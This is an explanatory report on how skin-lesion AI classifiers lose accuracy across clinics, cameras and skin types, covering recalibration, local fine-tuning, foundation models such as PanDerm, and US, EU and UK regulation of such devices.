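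Three of the eight methods improved AUPRC on all ten datasets. For the young New York patients, however, seven of the eight lowered AUROC and the other did not improve it. The only other drop in AUROC was for the young HAM10000 patients. These two datasets contain only 37 and 25 melanomas, so chance may explain part of the drops.

The low share of melanomas may matter too. Chamarthi and colleagues trained with equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, while only 4% to 8% of the lesions in these two datasets were melanomas. Forcing the features to match despite this difference could push those of some nevi towards those of melanomas. But most methods improved results for HAM10000's palms and soles and for the young Barcelona patients, where melanomas were about as rare, so this can't be the whole explanation.

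Even the improved scores are low. An AUROC of 0.64 on the New York body lesions is of little use in a clinic. The algorithms in the 2019 contest, trained on labelled Barcelona images, reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 on test images from the same hospital, although they were distinguishing more diagnoses.

In each training run, Chamarthi and colleagues also went through the images 20 times and kept the best of the 20 results. If they used the new images' labels to choose it, the scores are too high, because a clinic without labels couldn't do the same. Such a clinic also couldn't tell whether adaptation had helped or harmed.

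### Resetting the threshold and recalibrating

A clinic with some confirmed diagnoses can move the operating threshold without changing the network. In the 10,000-lesion example, lowering the threshold by 0.6, from 0.355 to −0.245, would restore the sensitivity and specificity the classifier had with the old camera.

This works only if the scores still rank the lesions well, which Moleanalyzer pro's did not at the two Queensland clinics.

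A threshold based on few melanomas is also unreliable. If a clinic has 20 melanomas and chooses the highest threshold that flags 19 of them, the measured sensitivity is 95%. On new patients from the same clinic, thresholds chosen this way would have an average sensitivity of about 90%, and 95 out of 100 would have a sensitivity between 75% and 99%. With 200 melanomas and a threshold that flags 190, that range narrows to between 91% and 97%.

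Heinlein and colleagues used 97 melanomas to set ADAE's threshold, with a minimum sensitivity of 85%. In the other hospitals, ADAE's sensitivity was well above that minimum, so it missed fewer melanomas than the minimum allowed but raised extra false alarms.

Recalibration changes the probabilities that a classifier gives. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to local diagnoses:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p))

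Here p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. In the earlier example of a move from a cancer clinic to a general practice, b is 1 and a is about −2.4. If the network is overconfident, b is below 1. For example, with a at 0 and b at 0.5, a probability of 80% becomes 67%.

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the lesions in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. It does help a doctor who reads the probability. But it has to use local cases, since Young and colleagues' network was still overconfident in San Francisco after they had calibrated it on other images.

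### Training on local images

Fine-tuning trains a network further on images from the clinic that will use it. This can teach the network what local lesions look like, which a new threshold can't do.

*DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) tested local training at a public university hospital in Brazil. Its smartphone app shows staff where to place the lesion, prompts them to retake blurred or badly exposed pictures, and records the dermatologist's diagnosis. The clinical photographs are taken from about 5 centimetres away, without a dermatoscope.

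The researchers trained several networks on PAD-UFES-20, a public collection of Brazilian smartphone photographs, and others on their own images. The networks chose among six diagnoses. The table gives their average accuracy on three collections.

| Training images | PAD-UFES-20 | DDI | DermAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 16.7% | 49.8% |
| PAD-UFES-20, poor pictures removed | 78.2% | 15.8% | 52.0% |
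| DermAI | 71.8% | 41.5% | 80.4% |
| DermAI and PAD-UFES-20, poor pictures removed | 85.1% | 57.0% | 85.1% |
| DermAI, PAD-UFES-20 and DDI | 79.7% | 77.8% | 79.6% |

Local training raised accuracy on local images by about 31 percentage points, far more than removing poor pictures from the public collection did. Adding DDI to the training images raised accuracy on DDI itself by 21 points, although Bezerra and colleagues write that it did not improve performance. Their statement is true for two other collections.

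The 80.4% is probably too high. The DermAI collection has 3,401 images of only 200 lesions, about 17 per lesion, and the paper does not say whether all the images of a lesion were kept in the same set, training or test. If they weren't, the networks were tested on some of the lesions they were trained on, which may have raised the score. The dermatologists' diagnoses also served as the reference standard, with biopsy results to be added later.

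The paper calls the method fine-tuning in its abstract but describes retraining in the main text. Which is correct matters, because a network already trained on PAD-UFES-20 would be expected to do well on it.

The experiment provides very little evidence about melanoma. The collection had 30 melanoma images, which could show just two melanomas at 17 images per lesion. A network can memorise so few lesions, along with their background and lighting, and testing it on other pictures of the same lesions would not reveal this. A clinic that fine-tunes a classifier therefore needs some melanomas for training and different ones for testing.

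Another option, which takes less computation, is to leave the network unchanged and fit only a simple model to its features. Kunwor and colleagues tried this with ten labelled examples for each of SCIN's seven broad categories of skin condition. Balanced accuracy was 41% with DermLIP and 39% with MONET, compared with 36% and 34% with the full training set. The network trained only on skin cancer images reached 19%.

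Ten examples were enough only when the network already extracted useful features. Even then, the best result was far too low for a diagnosis, and most of the test photographs showed rashes or infections.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

DermLIP, MONET and PanDerm are foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large and varied datasets before developers adapt them to particular tasks. According to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, PanDerm learned from over 2 million images of skin disease from 11 institutions, covering four types of imaging. It needed no diagnoses during pretraining, so its developers could use many more images than doctors could label.

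Anriot and colleagues compared PanDerm with an older network and 652 physicians, using 1,117 cases chosen to include rare and unusual tumours. Each physician's test had 100 of the cases.

| | Accuracy over nine diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, image-only version | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
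| Older network | 56.7% |

PanDerm's image-only version was 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the older network on the same cases. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the larger pretraining collection, because the two models may also differ in design and later training. S. Yan, the first author of the PanDerm paper, also co-authored the study, according to the citations in Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

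PanDerm still missed many cancers. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the image-only version correctly identified 94% of benign lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for separating benign from malignant. Its sensitivity must therefore have been about 70%. The physicians' balanced accuracy was only 0.65, but they were more cautious, and the most experienced had the highest sensitivity. With a lower threshold, PanDerm would also have caught more cancers, but it would have raised more false alarms.

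The study also suggests that foundation models remain vulnerable to distribution shift. PanDerm's accuracy fell by 6 points when it also received clinical photographs and patient details. Anriot and colleagues think the likely reason is that PanDerm was trained on close-ups but tested on photographs taken from further away. Many of the cancers that both versions missed seemed to be on acral skin, perhaps because public training images include few acral melanomas.

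Results by skin type are limited. *DermINO* (2025), which presents a competing foundation model, reports that the model's accuracy was stable across all six Fitzpatrick types on a collection of ordinary photographs, and that PanDerm did fairly well on types III and IV. DermINO's developers ran these tests themselves, and the results do not show how many melanomas either model would miss in dermatoscope images of dark skin. Darker skin was also under-represented in Anriot and colleagues' test.

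These results include no comparison of PanDerm's sensitivity for melanoma between clinics or cameras. Its pretraining images came from 11 institutions, but that does not show how it would perform at other institutions.

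## What do regulators and health services require?

American rules require the maker of a skin-lesion device to report accuracy by skin type and to test its software with named cameras. European and British device laws are less specific. None of the three requires separate results for each clinic, so a classifier can go on sale with good average accuracy and no evidence about how it performs at a particular hospital.

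| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each clinic | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Accuracy with each camera | Tests with named image hardware | Maker states the minimum hardware and shows reliable performance | Software and equipment must work safely together |
| Accuracy by skin type | Results for each group | Evidence must suit the intended patients, with no mention of skin type | As in the EU |
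| New phone or lens | New clearance if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless an agreed plan covers it | Outside assessor reviews significant changes | As in the EU for devices with EU approval |
| Missed melanoma that causes serious harm | Manufacturer and hospital report it | Manufacturer reports it | Manufacturer reports it |

### From MelaFind to the American rules of 2026

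The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and sorts them into three classes. Class III devices need premarket approval, the strictest review. Class II devices must meet "special controls", requirements written for one type of device. Makers of Class II devices usually need to show only that a product is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

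MelaFind, approved in 2011 as a class III device, photographed lesions at several wavelengths of light to help dermatologists decide whether to biopsy them. Its specificity was only 10%. According to Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*, this low specificity led to unnecessary biopsies and the end of the product. *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device* also cites its narrow range of uses, poor fit with clinic routines and limited insurance coverage as reasons it failed.

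In March 2026, the FDA moved MelaFind's type of device to class II, along with Nevisense, which measures how skin conducts electricity. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) sets out the new requirements:

- The device must flag at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanomas, or the maker must justify a lower figure.
- Doctors must be more accurate with the device than without it.
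- The maker must analyse results by age, skin type and "body site", which means the part of the body, not the clinic.
- The label must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm and name any groups for whom nobody has validated it.

The 90% minimum applies to the test as a whole, not to each skin type. A classifier that flagged 279 of 300 melanomas on light skin but only 5 of 10 on dark skin would still meet the minimum, with an overall sensitivity of 92%. The label would have to show the difference between skin types, and FDA reviewers could object to it.

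The FDA made this change against the advice of most of its expert panel, who wanted more information about how such devices perform in real use. Some panel members also asked the agency to list a gradual loss of accuracy as a risk. The FDA replied that MelaFind and Nevisense have fixed algorithms, which do not change with use. This addresses only part of the concern, since ADAE's algorithm was also fixed and still did much worse at one German hospital than at the others.

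The agency added a requirement to study each device after it goes on sale, though it can waive this if the earlier evidence is strong enough. It expects manufacturers to enrol all patients within three years of agreeing a study plan, so results for rarely studied groups could arrive more than three years after doctors start using a device.

These rules cover only devices that help doctors trained in skin cancer assess lesions they already find suspicious. The FDA says it would need more data before allowing devices for screening or triage, so a company could not use this route to sell software that does what DERM does in England.

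The FDA does not appear to have authorised any classifier for ordinary dermoscopic images by late 2026. In the March order, it accepted that devices could use such images but noted that current devices use other inputs. Dermalyser, a Swedish tool that reads dermoscopic images, is sold in Europe, and Dermatology Times (2025) reported that its maker expected an American launch in 2027 if the FDA cleared it. Dermatologists at the Mayo Clinic use the DEXI score, but HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026) does not indicate that the FDA has authorised it.

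### DermaSensor and the evidence on darker skin

In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. It shines white light into a lesion, measures the light that scatters back, and displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further" to help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient. Although DermaSensor does not classify images, its authorisation shows how the FDA deals with limited evidence on dark skin.

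The main study covered 1,579 lesions from 1,005 people at 22 sites in the United States and Australia. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024), the device flagged 95.5% of 224 high-risk lesions and cleared 20.7% of the others. Most of the high-risk lesions were basal cell or squamous cell carcinomas. The device flagged 24 of the 29 melanomas (83%).

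Just over a quarter of the participants had skin types IV to VI, but they had only 12 melanomas or severely atypical nevi. DermaSensor flagged 10 of the 12, while the family doctors recognised 8. The FDA considered this "suggestive of a margin of safety", but the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity in this group is about 55% to 95%.

The breakdown by skin type also doesn't show how few Black patients took part. The study recorded 276 people as having types IV to VI, but only seven of all its participants were Black. Only 29 participants were not recorded as White, so at least 247 of the 276 were. A manufacturer can therefore report results for every Fitzpatrick type with almost no evidence from Black patients.

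To address the gap, the FDA used the label to instruct doctors to rely mainly on their own clinical concern when deciding whether to refer pigmented lesions on skin types IV to VI. The label also excludes palms, soles and nails, as DERM does. According to CBS News' *Can AI detect skin cancer?*, the FDA also requires the company to run more tests in broadly representative groups, including people at lower risk of skin cancer.

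The advice to rely on clinical concern is cautious but not very helpful, since these doctors missed 4 of the 12 lesions. When one scan of a lesion gave the reassuring result, "Monitor", a second scan agreed only 46% of the time. The FDA judged this acceptable when considered with the clinical results and required the figures on the label.

### Replacing a phone or changing the algorithm

Under the 2026 US rules, a manufacturer must list the hardware that works with its software and test them together. If a clinic takes pictures with a phone that is not on the list, the FDA treats this as a possible use error. The clinic would be in the same position as the NHS staff who used an unapproved lens attachment with DERM.

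A manufacturer that wants to add the new phone has to consider whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the manufacturer needs a new clearance. The FDA gives new training images and a different operating threshold as examples of changes that could need one. Retraining the classifier and resetting its threshold are also among the main ways to restore lost accuracy, so a manufacturer may need a new clearance before doing either for a particular hospital.

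Since the end of 2022, American law has let manufacturers avoid repeated applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new clearance. A plan for a new phone could, for example, require staff to photograph the same lesions with the old and new phones and set a limit on how many lesions may be labelled differently.

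Such a plan does not allow a classifier to keep learning from each new patient. The FDA says such an algorithm would probably raise new safety questions and fall outside the rules for existing devices.

### Device classes in Europe and Britain

A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis is usually class IIa, but it is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent company called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence for all three classes. It examines the technical file of every class III device, but may examine files for only a sample of a manufacturer's class IIa devices.

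A device's class depends on its manufacturer's stated purpose for it. DERM is class III, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Its newer smartphone version, DERM Zero, is also class III and can clear a lesion without a clinician. The consumer app SkinVision also works from phone photographs, but SkinVision (2026) describes it as a class IIa device that "does not diagnose skin cancer". Both apps can give false reassurance, but only DERM Zero's maker claims its answer can replace a clinician's.

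The regulation requires clinical evidence for the intended patients and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. Manufacturers must update their safety reports every year for class III devices and at least every two years for class IIa devices. They must also state the minimum hardware their software needs and design phone software to account for the phone and the surrounding light. Great Britain has its own device regulations but still accepts CE-marked products.

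The EU's AI Act will add requirements that address distribution shift more directly. Developers of high-risk systems will have to use data that represents the people and places where the system will operate. Where appropriate, their instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for medical devices that need a notified body.

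### NICE's conditions for the NHS

NICE advises the NHS but does not license devices. Its *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) proposed more research on DERM and Moleanalyzer pro before any NHS use. The final guidance, in May 2025, instead allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence.

In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, Neil Daly, who founded the company that makes DERM, calls it the only AI that hospitals can use autonomously with core NHS funding. NICE recommends that a dermatologist review cases involving skin types V and VI. This is a stronger safeguard than DermaSensor's label, but it depends on staff recording the patient's skin type correctly.

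NICE also reminds the bodies that pay for care that they have a legal duty to consider equality. A hospital therefore has a reason to compare DERM's results between ethnic groups, even though device law does not require it to.

### Who has to report a missed melanoma

In the EU and Great Britain, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it. A missed melanoma can count as a serious incident if the software's answer contributed to serious harm. British clinicians and patients can also report problems through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and NICE says they should.

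American manufacturers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have helped cause. Hospitals must also report, but doctors' private offices have no legal duty to do so. DermaSensor is meant for family doctors, so cancers missed in private offices may go unreported, even though the FDA's decision summary says that missed cancers would count as adverse events in real use.

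All these duties depend on someone discovering the missed melanoma. A dermatologist who diagnoses it a year later may not know that software had cleared the same lesion, and the manufacturer can't report a case it never hears about. A single missed melanoma also doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, since every classifier misses some.

### How consumer apps reach the public

In March 2026, the FDA said that it had not authorised any phone or web app for laypeople to assess skin lesions. Yet all ten apps in the Northwestern test were available in April.

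American law defines a medical device by its intended use, so an app that only stores photographs of moles, or gives general information about skin cancer, may not need authorisation. Sellers can describe an app that also estimates risk in similar terms, but a disclaimer does not by itself exempt a product meant to detect disease.

An app can be on sale before any authority examines it. People had already used MelApp and Mole Detective when the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, took action against their sellers in 2015 for claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could detect melanoma.

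In Europe, older rules allowed many software makers to place their products in the lowest risk class and declare their own compliance. Some of those products can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers have applied for assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, and have not changed the products significantly. Users therefore can't tell from a CE mark alone whether a notified body has checked an app.

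SkinVision is seeking authorisation in the United States. The Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in the technology, will run the main trial that the FDA requires.

### Stricter evidence or earlier access

Demanding more evidence on dark skin is difficult because studies would need so many patients. The DermaSensor study found 12 high-risk pigmented lesions on skin types IV to VI among 1,579 lesions. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% requires 200 melanomas per group, and at the DermaSensor rate a study would need about 26,000 lesions to find that many on these skin types. Including palms, soles and nails would reduce the number.

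Some commenters on the FDA's proposal argued that a device should work on darker skin, while others preferred to phase in the evidence or warn doctors on the label. The FDA compromised by requiring results by skin type before sale and further studies afterwards for groups with few cases.

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, one respondent argued that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are in patients on non-urgent pathways, and that the resulting delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. NICE agreed that there was an unmet need. But its guidance covers urgent referrals, so DERM would help patients on non-urgent pathways only if it freed dermatologists to see them sooner.

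A new device can also lengthen the wait to see a dermatologist. In one DermaSensor experiment, 108 family doctors judged pictures of lesions with and without the device's result. They referred 82.0% of the cancers without it and 91.4% with it, but their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. If the same changes applied to 1,000 lesions like those in the main study, the doctors would refer about 13 more high-risk lesions and about 100 more benign ones. Where dermatologists are scarce, the extra referrals could delay another patient's melanoma diagnosis.

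The case for early access is therefore strongest when the software saves specialists' time and a clinician still checks the patients for whom evidence is lacking. It is weaker for a consumer app, because nobody checks the result.
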